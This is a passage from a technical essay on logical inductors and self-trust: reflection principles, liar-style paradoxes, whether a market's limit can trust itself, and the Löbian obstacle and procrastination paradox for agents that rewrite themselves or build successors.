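Let w now be the weight of the price that φₙ will have on day m, and let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. The self-trust theorem states that

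Eₙ(1(φₙ) · w) ≥ p · Eₙ(w),

apart from an error that converges to 0. The threshold p may vary with n and with the prices, and the margin may shrink at any rate that a program can compute in polynomial time. Dividing both sides by Eₙ(w) gives a statement close to the threshold rule: given that the later price will be above p, φₙ has a probability of at least p.

For example, suppose φₙ has a price of 0.2 today and the expected weight for p = 0.95 is 0.1. By the theorem, the cases with a high later price contribute at least about 0.095 to today's 0.2. The market can therefore assign φₙ a low probability today and still assign it a high probability supposing that its later price will be high.

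Dividing by the expected weight also magnifies the error. If the expected weight is 0.1, an error of 0.001 lowers the guaranteed conditional probability by only 0.01. If the expected weight is 0.001, the same error removes the guarantee. On any given day, the theorem therefore provides little guarantee about later opinions to which the market assigns very low probability.

### A liar about the later price

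The theorem would be false with a sharp threshold. Let φₙ be a liar sentence about the price on day m, equivalent to Pₘ('φₙ') < 0.5. Its price on day m is close to 0.5, by the argument for paradox resistance. Since the market's expected net change is zero, its price on day n is close to 0.5 too. The market therefore gives a probability of about 0.5 to the negation of φₙ, which says that the later price is at least 0.5.

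With a sharp threshold, the market would have to price the sentence "φₙ is true, and its price on day m is at least 0.5" at no less than about 0.25. But the second half is equivalent to ¬φₙ, so T refutes the whole sentence, and by day n the market rightly prices the sentence close to 0.

The smooth version avoids the problem. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the price on day m is so close to 0.5 that its weight is near 0 whether φₙ is true or false, so both sides of the inequality are near 0. With p = 0.49 and δ = 0.005, the weight is 1 in nearly all cases. The left side is then the price of φₙ, about 0.5, and the right side is about 0.49.

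Garrabrant and colleagues say, roughly, that the market's probability for the liar sentence is very low conditional on the later price being exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 conditional on the later price being extremely close to 0.5. They regard this as better than deference without exceptions. Someone who knows that her later self will face a paradox can predict that self's mistake, and should be free to do so.

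Smoothing also makes the inequality hold for the 2013 assignments. In almost every complete theory, P('G') differs from 0.3 by at most an infinitesimal, so its weight also varies by at most an infinitesimal. The weight can therefore no longer be used to tell which side of 0.3 the value is on.

### How a trader could profit from distrust

Garrabrant and colleagues derive self-trust from preemptive learning and do not describe a trader for it. The trader below is a reconstruction, and it uses a sharp threshold at first to keep the numbers simple.

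The later price of φₙ counts as high if it is above 0.9. If a share of "the later price of φₙ is high" costs 0.10 today, and a share of "φₙ is true, and its later price is high" costs 0.05, then the market's current probability for φₙ, given that its later price is high, is only 0.5.

1. On day n, the trader buys one share of the conjunction for 0.05. It sells 0.9 shares of "the later price is high" for 0.09, which leaves it 0.04 ahead.
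2. If the price on day m is not high, both kinds of share become worthless, and the trader keeps its 0.04.
3. If the price is high, say 0.92, the conjunction is now worth about as much as φₙ itself. The trader sells its share for about 0.92 and buys back the 0.9 shares for about 0.90. It ends up about 0.06 ahead.

If the market keeps making this mistake, the trader can repeat the trades and gain without limit, as long as it caps its unsettled positions, as the trader in the argument for paradox resistance does. As in van Fraassen's betting argument, the trader makes a conditional bet today and the opposite bet later.

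Step 3 fails for the liar with a threshold of 0.5. On day m the market can't determine whether its price for φₙ is just above or just below 0.5, so the conjunction is worth almost nothing, although φₙ costs about 0.5. Weighting the shares by a continuous function of the later price removes the dependence on such tiny differences.

### When a later self deserves no trust

Philosophers have found many cases in which people should not defer to their later credences. Briggs sorts them into six types:

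| Case | What the person expects | Briggs's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A drug makes people 99% sure that they can fly | To take the drug | She should not defer |
| Someone is eating spaghetti | To forget this, and to remember only that she has spaghetti 10% of the time | She should not defer |
| Monks take a traveller over the mountains, but would have given her the same memories if they had gone by sea | To doubt her true memories | She should not defer |
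| A persuasive magician reports how a coin landed | To believe him completely, though he may be guessing | She should defer in part |
| A scientist has strong evidence for a discovery | To find good reasons to doubt it within months | She should defer |
| A university turns agnostics into believers | To adopt its standards of evidence | It depends on whether the new standards are better |

In the magician's case, you are 90% sure that he knows the result, and otherwise he guesses. Given that you will end up certain of heads, the probability of heads is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, not 1. Briggs writes this as a general rule, Distorted Reflection:

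P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D.

D is the average amount by which you expect r to exceed the credence your later evidence would justify by your present standards. In this example, D is 0.05.

Briggs shows that the full principle holds for a person who is certain that she will update by conditionalizing (replacing her credences with her earlier credences given the new evidence) and that the evidence will be true. The proof also assumes that she knows her own credences exactly, that her possible bodies of evidence exclude one another and cover every case, and that she can be sure conditionalizing is the right way to update. A person who breaks the principle may simply doubt that she will update properly, which Briggs calls self-doubt and distinguishes from incoherence. The bookmaker can exploit self-doubt, but someone who expects to take the drug is right to doubt herself.

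A logical inductor does not meet Briggs's conditions, because its estimates of its own prices are only approximate, and those prices change with further computation as well as with new theorems. The self-trust theorem relies instead on the fact that no efficiently computable trader exploits the whole sequence of prices. It does not require Briggs's conditions, or that the market assign probability 1 to its later prices being sound.

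This fact excludes most of the troublesome cases. The deductive process lists only theorems and never withdraws one, so the market never loses evidence or receives evidence that is false relative to T. If something like the drug raised the price of a refutable sentence to 0.99 again and again, a trader could profit by selling that sentence, and the market would not be a logical inductor. Distrusting the later prices on earlier days would then be justified, because the later prices would be at fault.

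One version of the drug case does affect the theorem. A market is still a logical inductor if someone changes its prices on only finitely many days, so the prices of day 1,000,000 could be scrambled. The theorem allows the market on an earlier day to defer to those prices anyway, or to not defer to them, with good reason.

### Uncertainty about what the evidence supports

Dorst objects to van Fraassen's principle even for people who expect no mishap, if they may be uncertain what their own evidence supports. In one example, three engineers share evidence about whether a plane is safe, and their credences are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Mil, the engineer with 0.7, thinks the evidence might support any of the three. She leans towards the engineer with 0.5, but has stayed at 0.7 out of respect for the one with 0.9. If she learns that the evidence supports 0.7, she also learns that the engineer with 0.9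 was wrong, so she should drop to 0.6. The version of Reflection that defers to the evidence would keep her at 0.7.

The problem is general. Dorst cites a theorem by Dov Samet which implies that, in finite models, this version of Reflection rules out rational uncertainty about what one's evidence supports, unless people must be certain of something false.

Dorst replaces it with a principle called Trust, which extends the threshold rule to every background assumption q. Trust requires the probability of φ to be at least t, given q and given that the trusted assignment gives φ a probability of at least t conditional on q. It permits Mil's uncertainty but rules out the case of the clock. In Dorst's models, Trust is also equivalent to the value of evidence, an idea I. J. Good made famous in 1967. Evidence has value in this sense if, in every choice, a person expects to do at least as well by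 choosing in light of the evidence as by fixing any one option in advance. Someone betting on odd or even would do better to fix the bet before glimpsing the clock than to choose it afterward.

The inductor satisfies a smooth counterpart of Trust for any fixed q consistent with T. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor conditioned on q is a logical inductor for T with q added, so the self-trust theorem also applies to its conditional prices.

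These results also give a limited form of the value of evidence. Suppose the policy is to buy Xₙ for 0.7 on day m, in an amount equal to the weight given to the market's day-m expected value of Xₙ being above 0.7. By the result for weighted cases, the market's day-n expectation of the profit from this policy is at least 0, apart from an error that converges to 0.

Mil's problem does not arise in the same form, because the theorems concern the prices the market will actually set rather than the prices its evidence supports. A weight that selects later prices between a and b gives a smooth version of Skyrms's interval principle, which is stronger than a threshold. Samet's result is no obstacle, because the market's uncertainty about its own present prices shrinks towards zero. But Dorst's objection applies to anyone who reads the later prices as the best possible judgment on the theorems listed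 so far, because trust in those prices does not rule out better ones.

### A paradox at probability zero

Spohn applies Reflection only to empirical claims about the external world, and treats the epistemology of the formal sciences as a very different topic. This restriction avoids liar sentences, but it also excludes nearly everything to which a logical inductor assigns probabilities. Schechter argues in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* that without such a restriction, even very weak deference can lead to a contradiction. His argument uses the principle that the rational credence in "A is true, and the rational credence in A is 0" is 0, which follows from the threshold rule for low values with t = 0. The contradiction arises for a sentence L that is equivalent to "the rational credence in L is 0".

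1. By the principle, "L is true, and the rational credence in L is 0" has credence 0.
2. Both halves of this sentence are equivalent to L, so L has credence 0.
3. This is what L states, so we have proved L.
4. Anything we have proved has a rational credence above 0, which contradicts step 2.

Unlike most versions of the liar paradox, the argument uses only simple rules for "and", plus a few assumptions about credence, so giving up the law of excluded middle would not block it.

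The 2013 assignments satisfy the principle for every sentence φ. If P(φ) is positive, P is certain that P('φ') is positive, and if P(φ) is 0, any conjunction containing φ has probability 0. The argument fails for them at step 4. For the sentence Z, equivalent to P('Z') = 0, P(Z) is 0 and Z is true. We can prove Z from the schema, but T cannot prove it, so P need not give Z positive probability. Schechter defends step 4 by saying that supporters of such principles regard them as something like conceptual truths, which one may use in proofs. Like inner reflection, the principle can hold of P without being safe to add as an axiom.

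The argument fails at step 2 for a logical inductor, because its deference is only approximate. Let Zₙ be equivalent to "the price of Zₙ on day n is 0". The price converges to 0, since a positive price makes Zₙ false and a trader could profit by selling it. But the price can be exactly 0 on only finitely many days. Suppose a trader buys one share of Zₙ if the price is at most 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, nothing if it is 1/2ⁿ or more, and a proportionate amount in between. It spends less than 1 in total and gains 1 from every day on which the price is 0, so infinitely many such days would give it unlimited profit, which a logical inductor doesn't allow. So from some day on, the price of Zₙ is small but positive, and Zₙ is false.

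## Whether a logical inductor's limit trusts itself

The self-trust theorem covers any later day that a program can compute, however distant. It does not cover P∞, the limit of the prices, which they may never reach on any day. P∞ is the closest thing a logical inductor has to a final probability assignment. It is coherent, unlike the daily prices, so we can ask whether it satisfies the reflection schema for sentences about its own values. Throughout this section, the inductor works over Peano arithmetic (PA).

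### Certainty only about theorems

P∞ gives probability 1 only to theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that it gives probability 0 only to sentences that PA refutes, so an independent sentence, one that PA neither proves nor refutes, gets a value strictly in between. The value cannot be 0 because, if the price of an independent sentence φ fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share when the price drops below 1/2, another when it drops below 1/4, a third below 1/8, and so on. It would collect an unlimited number of shares for less than 1 in total. Since PA never refutes φ, some possible world always makes every share worth 1, so the trader would exploit the market.

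The sentence Con(PA), which states that PA is consistent, is independent of PA, so its limiting price c lies strictly between 0 and 1. Still, for any computable function f, the day-n price of "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) symbols or fewer" converges to 1.

How much doubt remains depends on the inductor. We can add a trader to the algorithm that buys Con(PA) below 0.9 and sells it above 0.9. If its budget is far larger than the other traders', the limiting probability of Con(PA) is exactly 0.9. The same method works for any independent sentence and any rational number strictly between 0 and 1.

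Arithmetic can express claims about P∞, although no program computes it. The sentence P∞('φ') > 0.3 is shorthand for "there is a rational number b above 0.3 such that, from some day on, the price of φ always exceeds b". Unlike a claim about one day's price, a claim about the limit concerns infinitely many days, and PA may be unable to settle it.

### No inductor's limit satisfies the schema

These facts rule out the schema for every logical inductor over PA. This conclusion follows from the theorems above, but Garrabrant and colleagues do not state it.

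1. Suppose P∞ satisfied the schema. It would then give probability 1 to every true sentence of the form a < P∞('φ') < b.
2. P∞ gives probability 1 only to theorems, so PA would prove all of these sentences.
3. A program could then find P∞(φ) to any accuracy, by searching for a proof of such a sentence with a and b close together.
4. P∞ is coherent, so this program could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

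The failure also occurs with wide margins. Theorems have the value 1 and refutable sentences have the value 0, and an interval narrower than 1 cannot contain both. The program in step 3 would therefore succeed even if PA proved, for each sentence, only that its value lies in one such interval. So for some φ, there is no interval narrower than 1 that P∞ is certain contains its own value for φ.

P∞ is limit computable, but so is the assignment in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which satisfies the schema, so limit computability is not the obstacle. That assignment gives probability 1 to many facts about itself that its base theory does not prove, and an inductor's limit cannot do that.

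The deductive process cannot supply all the missing facts. Facts about daily prices would add nothing in the limit, because PA already proves them. Facts about P∞ would help, but the argument above applies to any program that lists a consistent set of sentences including the theorems of PA. If the list implied every true interval statement about the limit, the limit would be computable. Listing guesses would not solve the problem, because the process never withdraws a sentence. If it listed P∞('φ') > 0.5 while the price of φ was 0.6, and the price later settled at 0.4, P∞ would assign probability 1 to a false sentence.

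### Garrabrant's question

A weaker kind of trust might still be possible. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether some logical inductor over PA meets two conditions for every sentence φ:

1. PA proves that P∞('φ') exists and lies between 0 and 1.
2. The difference between Pₙ(φ) and Eₙ(P∞('φ')) converges to 0.

The first condition is included because the market's expectations are defined only for quantities that PA proves to have a single value. The second is the theorem of no expected net update with the limit in place of a later day, but it doesn't follow from that theorem because P∞(φ) need not be computable. A comment under *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* mentioned a condition of this kind as a promising basis for self-trust.

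In the limit, the second condition requires the average of P∞('φ') over complete theories, weighted by P∞, to equal P∞(φ). If P∞(φ) is 0.4, half the weight could go to theories in which the value is 0.2 and half to theories in which it is 0.6. Because the condition allows P∞ to be uncertain about its own values, the argument against the schema does not apply.

### A market that would stop at a contradiction

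Garrabrant's own example meets the first condition but not the second. It adds a clause to the standard algorithm that sets all prices to 0 forever if the deductive process ever turns out to be inconsistent. PA is consistent, so the clause never takes effect and the market is still a logical inductor. PA cannot prove that the clause never takes effect, but it can prove that the limit exists either way. If PA is consistent, the usual proof of convergence applies, and if it is inconsistent, every limit is 0.

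Now let φ be ⊤, the trivially true sentence. Its price converges to 1. But PA proves that P∞('⊤') is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, so the market's expectation of P∞('⊤') converges to

c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0 = c.

With c = 0.9, the market prices ⊤ at almost 1, but its expected value for the limit of that price is about 0.9. A higher c narrows the gap but cannot close it, because c is always below 1.

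This P∞ therefore lacks the trust in closed conditions that the schema secures, though Garrabrant's post does not discuss this. PA proves that P∞('⊤') = 0 is equivalent to the inconsistency of PA, so P∞ gives probability 1 − c, or 0.1 here, to the closed condition P∞('⊤') = 0. The schema would require 0, because P∞('⊤') is in fact 1. P∞ also gives probability 0.9 to the true open condition P∞('⊤') > 0.99, where the schema would require 1.

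Such errors can also arise without the extra clause. Suppose that PA proves the limit exists, and let K be a liar sentence equivalent to P∞('K') < 0.5. If PA proved K, P∞('K') would be 1 and K would be false. If PA refuted K, P∞('K') would be 0 and K would be true. So K is independent of PA, and an extra trader can hold P∞('K') at, say, 0.3. K is then true, but PA never proves it, so no trader can collect by buying it at the low price. This P∞ gives probability 0.7 to the false closed condition P∞('K') ≥ 0.5.

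Garrabrant's second condition would exclude that market. With 70% of the weight on values of at least 0.5, the average of P∞('K') is at least 0.35, which is more than 0.3. In general, let p be the limit of K. Values below 0.5 have weight p and the rest have weight 1 − p, so the average lies between 0.5(1 − p) and 0.5p + (1 − p). The condition requires the average to equal p, so p must be between 1/3 and 2/3. The schema would require p to be exactly 0.5, so the second condition is much weaker for this sentence, but it still excludes large errors.

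The second condition is much stricter about theorems. If φ is a theorem, then P∞(φ) = 1. An average of values that never exceed 1 can equal 1 only if P∞ is certain that P∞('φ') is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. Since P∞ is certain only of theorems, PA must prove each of these statements. So a solution needs a market for which PA can prove that theorems end up with prices near 1, even though PA cannot prove its own consistency.

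Garrabrant suggested starting with an algorithm that accepts a new sentence only if that sentence is propositionally consistent with those already accepted. PA would then prove that the market is an inductor over some consistent set of sentences, even if PA could not prove that this set is PA.

### A proposed construction and a withdrawn step

A comment under Garrabrant's post proposes roughly this construction. The deductive process lists the theorems of PA as usual. If a new batch would make the list inconsistent, the process drops that batch and stops listing theorems. From then on, it adds the alphabetically first sentence consistent with the list so far. No batch ever makes the list inconsistent, but PA can now prove that the list stays consistent whether or not PA itself is consistent. PA can therefore prove that the prices converge, which gives the first condition.

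The construction also works for ⊤ and every other theorem. Each theorem appears on the list by some particular day, and PA can prove that the list is still consistent on that day. So PA proves that the theorem stays on the list and that its price converges to 1.

For the second condition, let ψₙ be the sentence "the price of φ on day n is within ε of its limit". The comment argues that the condition holds if, for every ε > 0, the market's day-n price of ψₙ approaches 1. It then claims that PA proves ψₙ for all but finitely many n, since PA proves that the prices converge. If so, the price of ψₙ would approach 1, because the market learns any sequence of theorems that a program can write out quickly. The comment's author later withdrew the claim about PA as false. A modified proof worked for the theory PA + ¬Con(PA), but the author took this as a sign that the construction was broken.

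A proof of convergence shows that there is a day after which the price stays within ε of the limit, but it need not identify that day. PA can compute Pₙ(φ), so a proof of ψₙ would place the limit in an interval of width 2ε. By the argument against the schema, for some φ, PA cannot prove that the limit lies in any particular interval narrower than 1. If ε is below 1/2, PA therefore proves none of ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃, ... for that φ.

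The market may still price ψₙ near 1 for some other reason. The doubt is about independent sentences. If PA were inconsistent, the process would go on to settle every sentence in alphabetical order, so each limit would be 0 or 1. Nothing in the construction seems to make the average of these values agree with the current price.

The same author had first tried to freeze the prices on the day a contradiction appears. If PA is inconsistent, the limit is then the price on that day, and a logical inductor trusts its prices on later days. But the self-trust theorem applies only to days that a program can compute, and the market comes to assign almost no probability to a contradiction by any such day.

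In a second comment, this author gives a partial result about computable dates. The author claims that the market's expectation of Pₘ('φ'), given Con(PA), approaches Pₙ(φ) as n grows, where m is a later day given by a deferral function. The same must then hold given ¬Con(PA), so the consistency of PA makes no difference to the prices that the market expects on computable dates. For example, if the price is 0.4 and c is 0.9, the market's overall expectation is also about 0.4. Since 0.4 = 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × x, the expectation x given ¬Con(PA) must be 0.4 too.

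The posted proof goes through the expected value of P∞('φ') given Con(PA), and equates it with the expected prices on days n and m. This looks like the withdrawn step again, and the comment gives no separate argument for it. But the claim has a simpler proof that avoids the limit:

1. The price of φ converges, so from some n on, Pₙ(φ) and Pₘ(φ) differ by less than ε.
2. PA proves each of these facts by computing the two prices, so the market's probability for them approaches 1.
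3. The probability of Con(PA) converges to c, which is above 0. Conditioning on it therefore multiplies the remaining doubt by at most about 1/c, and the doubt still shrinks to zero.
4. By introspection, the market also knows the current price to within a shrinking margin, so its conditional expectation of Pₘ('φ') approaches Pₙ(φ).

Step 2 is not available for P∞, because PA cannot in general compare a price with a limit by calculation.

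### Why the limit is not itself a logical inductor

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that a trader can exploit any market whose prices never change. We therefore cannot apply the theorems about logical inductors to P∞ by treating it as a market that posts the same prices every day.

The proof uses a tree of sentences. Level m has 2ᵐ sentences, and PA proves that exactly one of them is true but does not settle which. The prices on each level must add up to 1, because otherwise a trader could make a sure profit by trading the whole level. So at least one sentence on level m has a price of at most 1/2ᵐ.

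Each day, the trader sells whatever it holds and spends 1 on the next sentence in the tree. Since prices never change, each sale returns the 1 it spent, so it can never lose more than 1. When it reaches a sentence that costs 1/2ᵐ, it gets 2ᵐ shares, which are worth 2ᵐ in any world where that sentence is true. Its possible gains therefore have no upper bound. In an ordinary logical inductor, prices can fall between purchase and resale, so the trader's losses can exceed 1.

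The post suggests that the criterion may therefore be too strict, and proposes two narrower definitions of exploitation. One would count a trader's unlimited gains only if the worlds in which it makes them have positive total weight. In the proof, the trader's gains can all occur in a single world, found by always following the cheaper branch of the tree. No program can list the sentences on that branch, because Garrabrant and colleagues show that if a program lists a consistent set of sentences, their probabilities under P∞ are all above some fixed positive number.

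The other suggestion is to require the trader's value to tend to infinity in some world, not just reach higher and higher peaks. In the proof, the trader is usually 1 behind and only occasionally far ahead. Eisenstat replied that constant prices would probably fail this test too. In his sketch, a trader spends 1/2ⁿ, for each n, on the conjunction of the first n sentences in a sequence. The sentences are chosen so that this conjunction costs at most 1/2ⁿ. The trader spends at most 1 in total, and if all the sentences are true, each purchase pays at least 1. Eisenstat also corrected the post's original tree, which used consistency statements. Some of its branches were impossible, because the consistency of PA + Con(PA) implies the consistency of PA. A tree of self-referential sentences avoids the problem.

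A fixed-point argument like the one from 2013 also faces an obstacle, because Kakutani's theorem needs a convex set. In a comment on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, Eisenstat asked whether the limits of logical inductors form a convex set. The reply was that they don't, because there are only countably many programs, and therefore only countably many computable inductors and limits, whereas two different limits have uncountably many mixtures. The reply left open whether mixtures with computable weights are also limits.

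Garrabrant also asked whether the self-trust theorem has an analogue for P∞, and whether a simple extra condition on inductors would guarantee sensible beliefs about their limits. Nobody appears to have published an answer to any of these questions, either a construction or a proof that none exists. In September 2025, his post had only the two comments described here.

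## From trusting one's probabilities to trusting a successor

In the results so far, a reasoner judges its own current or future probabilities. An agent that rewrites its own program, or builds another agent to carry on its work, has to judge reasoning it has not done and may never do. This problem led to the 2013 workshop.

### The Löbian obstacle

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe an agent with a default action that its designers consider safe, such as doing nothing. A component they don't fully trust, called the suggester, looks for a better one. With each suggestion, the suggester must supply a proof, in some theory T, that the expected payoff is at least as high as that of the default. If the proof is missing or faulty, the agent takes the default action.

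Suppose the suggestion is to rewrite the agent. The successor would have the same design and a default at least as good as the old one. The case for approving it is short:

1. The successor will either take its default action or take an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. If T proves that an action is at least as good as the default, then it is.
3. So the successor will do at least as well as its default.

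T can prove step 1 by inspecting the successor's program. Step 2 is harder because the agent doesn't know which proofs the successor will find, so it needs the general statement "if T proves φ, then φ" for every φ that compares an action with the default. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it already proves every such φ. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, T would then prove that no action is worse than the successor's default, which makes the default the worst possible policy. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, means that an agent using a reasonable T cannot approve the rewrite, even though the successor would reason exactly as the agent does now.

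The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be standard set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ add to Tₙ the statement that Tₙ's proofs are reliable. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent reaches T₀ and has to stop.

Fallenstein and Soares also report an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, in which each theory proves that the next is reliable about statements of one kind. These are statements that something holds at every time, where a program can check whether it holds at any particular time, as in "the AI never destroys the world". Comparisons of total payoff also have this form if the agent discounts later payoffs. The restriction is essential. In a note from a December 2013 workshop, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart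 Armstrong: if each theory in an infinite series extending Peano arithmetic (PA) proves the full soundness of the next, then none of them is true of the ordinary whole numbers.

One reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* asked why people should solve this problem in advance, since a capable AI would not risk rewriting itself until it had found its own solution. The reply was that such an AI would then do nothing productive, so nobody would build it. Developers would instead build something they understood less well, whose good behaviour was only a pattern they had observed.

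Yudkowsky wrote that the theory still lacked a version that a program could compute and a walkthrough of a self-modifying agent that uses it, and he did not claim that the reflection schema had removed the obstacle. Garrabrant and colleagues later supplied a computable reasoner with probabilities about its own probabilities. But their self-trust theorem compares the prices of a single market on different days, and the market neither chooses actions nor designs successors.

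### Löb's theorem with probabilities

Replacing proof with probability would not help if Löb's theorem also held in a probabilistic form. Let □ₐφ mean "P('φ') is at least 1 − a", so that with a = 0.1 it means that φ has a probability of at least 0.9. A probabilistic Löb theorem would state that, for every a below 1, if P assigns probability 1 to □ₐφ → φ, then P assigns probability 1 to φ.

Löb's proof uses three facts about provability. Suppose P obeys the reflection schema and is certain of its own coherence. The probabilistic counterparts of the three facts are then as follows:

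1. If P is certain of φ, it is certain that P('φ') is above any given number less than 1.
2. P is certain that if P('φ') is at least r, then the statement "P('φ') is at least r − s" has a probability of at least 1 − t. Here s and t can be any positive numbers.
3. P is certain that if φ → ψ has a probability of at least 1 − a, and φ has a probability of at least 1 − b, then ψ has a probability of at least 1 − a − b.

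In provability logic the third fact involves no loss, because a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ together make a proof of ψ. With probabilities, beliefs of 0.9 in φ → ψ and 0.9 in φ guarantee only 0.8 in ψ, because the two beliefs can fail in different cases. For example, φ∧ψ may have probability 0.8, φ∧¬ψ 0.1 and ¬φ∧¬ψ 0.1. Over a chain of ten implications, each with probability 0.9, the guarantee can fall to zero.

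This loss does not stop Löb's proof, because we can start with doubts small enough to leave room for it. The proof stops at the margin s in the second fact. Suppose P is certain of "if P('φ') ≥ 0.9, then φ". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to "if P('L') ≥ 0.95, then φ". P can be certain of each step in this argument:

1. Suppose P('L') ≥ 0.96.
2. By the second fact, the statement "P('L') ≥ 0.95" has a probability of at least 0.97.
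3. L and that statement together imply φ, so by the third fact P('φ') ≥ 0.96 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.93.
4. Since 0.93 is above 0.9, φ follows.

P therefore assigns probability 1 to "if P('L') ≥ 0.96, then φ". If this sentence were L, P would assign probability 1 to L, hence to "P('L') ≥ 0.95", and hence to φ, as in Löb's theorem. But the threshold in L is 0.95, not 0.96. The two thresholds can be as close as we like, but they can't be equal, because step 2 needs a positive margin.

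A counterexample shows that no other proof could succeed. Let φ be a contradiction, ⊥. Since P(⊥) = 0, the schema makes P certain that P('⊥') < 0.9. P is then certain of "if P('⊥') ≥ 0.9, then ⊥", because it is certain that the "if" part is false. The probabilistic Löb theorem would make P certain of ⊥, to which it gives probability 0. (The classical counterpart of this conditional is the consistency of T, which T cannot prove.)

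### Permission to trust, and reasons to trust

In November 2025, Abram Demski compared the two cases in *Comparing Payor & Löb*. He calls □x → x "reliability" and the belief that it holds "trust". In provability logic, Löb's theorem implies that T trusts itself about x only if it already believes x, so trust and belief are equivalent. They are not equivalent with probabilities, because someone can think that their opinion about x is very probably accurate while giving x a low probability.

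The failure of the theorem therefore removes a proof that self-trust is impossible, but it does not show that any probability deserves trust. For example, if P(φ) is 0.2, P assigns probability 1 to the conditional "if P('φ') ≥ 0.9, then φ" because it assigns probability 0 to the "if" part. This holds whether or not 0.2 is a reasonable probability for φ. If P(φ) is 0.95, P assigns probability 1 to the "if" part, so the conditional has the same probability as φ, 0.95. The conditional adds no evidence about φ in either case.

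An agent can easily trust a successor that it knows will use exactly the same P, since it knows the successor's probabilities to within any margin and already agrees with them. But no program can compute such a P, and successors are often built to reason better than their predecessors. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that has to reason about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is.

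A logical inductor need not trust a different logical inductor. Suppose one market's price for Con(PA), the consistency of PA, converges to 0.9 and another's converges to 0.5, which is possible because we are free to add traders to a market. A program computes the second market's prices, so the first market's probability that the second price is below 0.6 approaches 1. Yet the first market's price for Con(PA), conditional on the second price being below 0.6, stays near 0.9. The first market therefore doesn't defer to the second, although no efficiently computable trader can exploit either of them. Their prices do converge to the same value for every sentence that PA proves or refutes. An inductor therefore has some reason to trust another's eventual prices for those sentences, but the logical induction criterion gives it no reason to trust them for other sentences.

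### Putting a task off for ever

Too much trust in a successor is also dangerous. Fallenstein and Soares describe an example called the procrastination paradox, in which an agent's only goal is that someone press a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found a good argument that someone will press it later still. Since it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, it waits. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

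An agent that uses ordinary set theory avoids the paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. It can't prove that its later self's arguments are reliable, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. A solution to the obstacle must therefore allow safe rewrites without allowing endless delay.

The button example also explains the theorem about infinite series of theories. Suppose each theory Tₙ proves the soundness of Tₙ₊₁, and the agent on day n presses the button unless Tₙ proves that someone will press it on a later day. Tₙ proves that on day n + 1, either the agent presses or Tₙ₊₁ has proved that someone will press later. Since Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, it proves that someone will press after day n, so the agent on day n doesn't press. This holds for every n, so nobody ever presses. Each theory proves that someone presses on some day, but also proves, for each particular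 day, that nobody presses on that day. Such a theory can't be true of the ordinary whole numbers.

Fallenstein and Soares, drawing on Fallenstein's report "Procrastination in probabilistic logic", write that the 2013 system is subject to the paradox "in almost the same form". The following version is a reconstruction from the schema. Let Sₙ be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button", and let agent n press if and only if P(Sₙ) is below 0.99.

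1. Suppose P(Sₙ) < 0.99 for some n. Sₙ₊₁ implies Sₙ, so P(Sₙ₊₁) < 0.99 as well.
2. This is an open condition, so P is certain that P('Sₙ₊₁') < 0.99, and therefore certain that agent n + 1 presses.
3. Then P(Sₙ) = 1, which contradicts step 1.

So P(Sₙ) is at least 0.99 for every n, and no agent ever presses. Each agent waits because it assigns a high probability to a false sentence. The argument works for any threshold above 0, so requiring more confidence before waiting doesn't help. With the threshold at 1, the argument matches the reflective oracle case described earlier.

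A logical inductor does no better. This follows from the theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues, though they do not discuss the case. Let agent n press on day n exactly if the market's price for Sₙ that day is below 0.99. If infinitely many agents pressed, every Sₙ would be true, and PA could prove each one by computing the prices on a later day when an agent presses. The market's prices approach 1 on any sequence of theorems that a program can write out quickly. So from some day on, the price of Sₙ on day n would be above 0.99 and the agents would stop pressing, which is a contradiction. Therefore only finitely many agents press. After the last one, the price of Sₙ on day n is never below 0.99, although Sₙ is false.

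This mistake arises only because the sentence has no deadline. Let Dₙ be the sentence "some agent presses after day n and no later than day 2n". Once the agents have stopped for good, every Dₙ is false and PA can refute it by calculation, so its price falls towards 0. The same holds for any later deadline that a program can compute. The market ends up assigning a high probability to someone pressing eventually, but a low probability to anyone pressing by any such deadline.

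If the agents act on Dₙ instead of Sₙ, some of them press the button. Suppose agent n presses it exactly when the price of Dₙ is below 0.99. If the agents ever stopped pressing for good, the price of Dₙ would fall below 0.99 and they would start again, so infinitely many of them press.

Fallenstein suggested a more general remedy of this kind for reflective oracles, which *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reports. It allows only payoffs that are continuous in the agents' actions, so that actions in the distant future make little difference. Discounting has this effect. A commenter on that post questions whether people's values are like this, asking if a wonderful civilization that eventually dies out could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely.

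One commenter found the paradox hard to take seriously because infinite situations seem so unlikely and so many ways of reasoning fail on them. Another pointed out that in a finite universe some agent will eventually press the button. The argument for studying the paradox anyway was that people see at once, even in the infinite case, that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it now, so a theory that doesn't reach this conclusion fails to capture how they reason. The infinite sequence is unrealistic, but it exposes an error that could go unnoticed for a long time in a long finite sequence.

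### Options the agent never takes

An agent that can rewrite itself has to compare doing so with its other possible actions. This comparison can go wrong even if P is coherent and obeys the schema. For example, the agent described earlier takes a sure 5 from option B, although option A pays 10 unless the sentence G is true. G is false and has probability 0.1.

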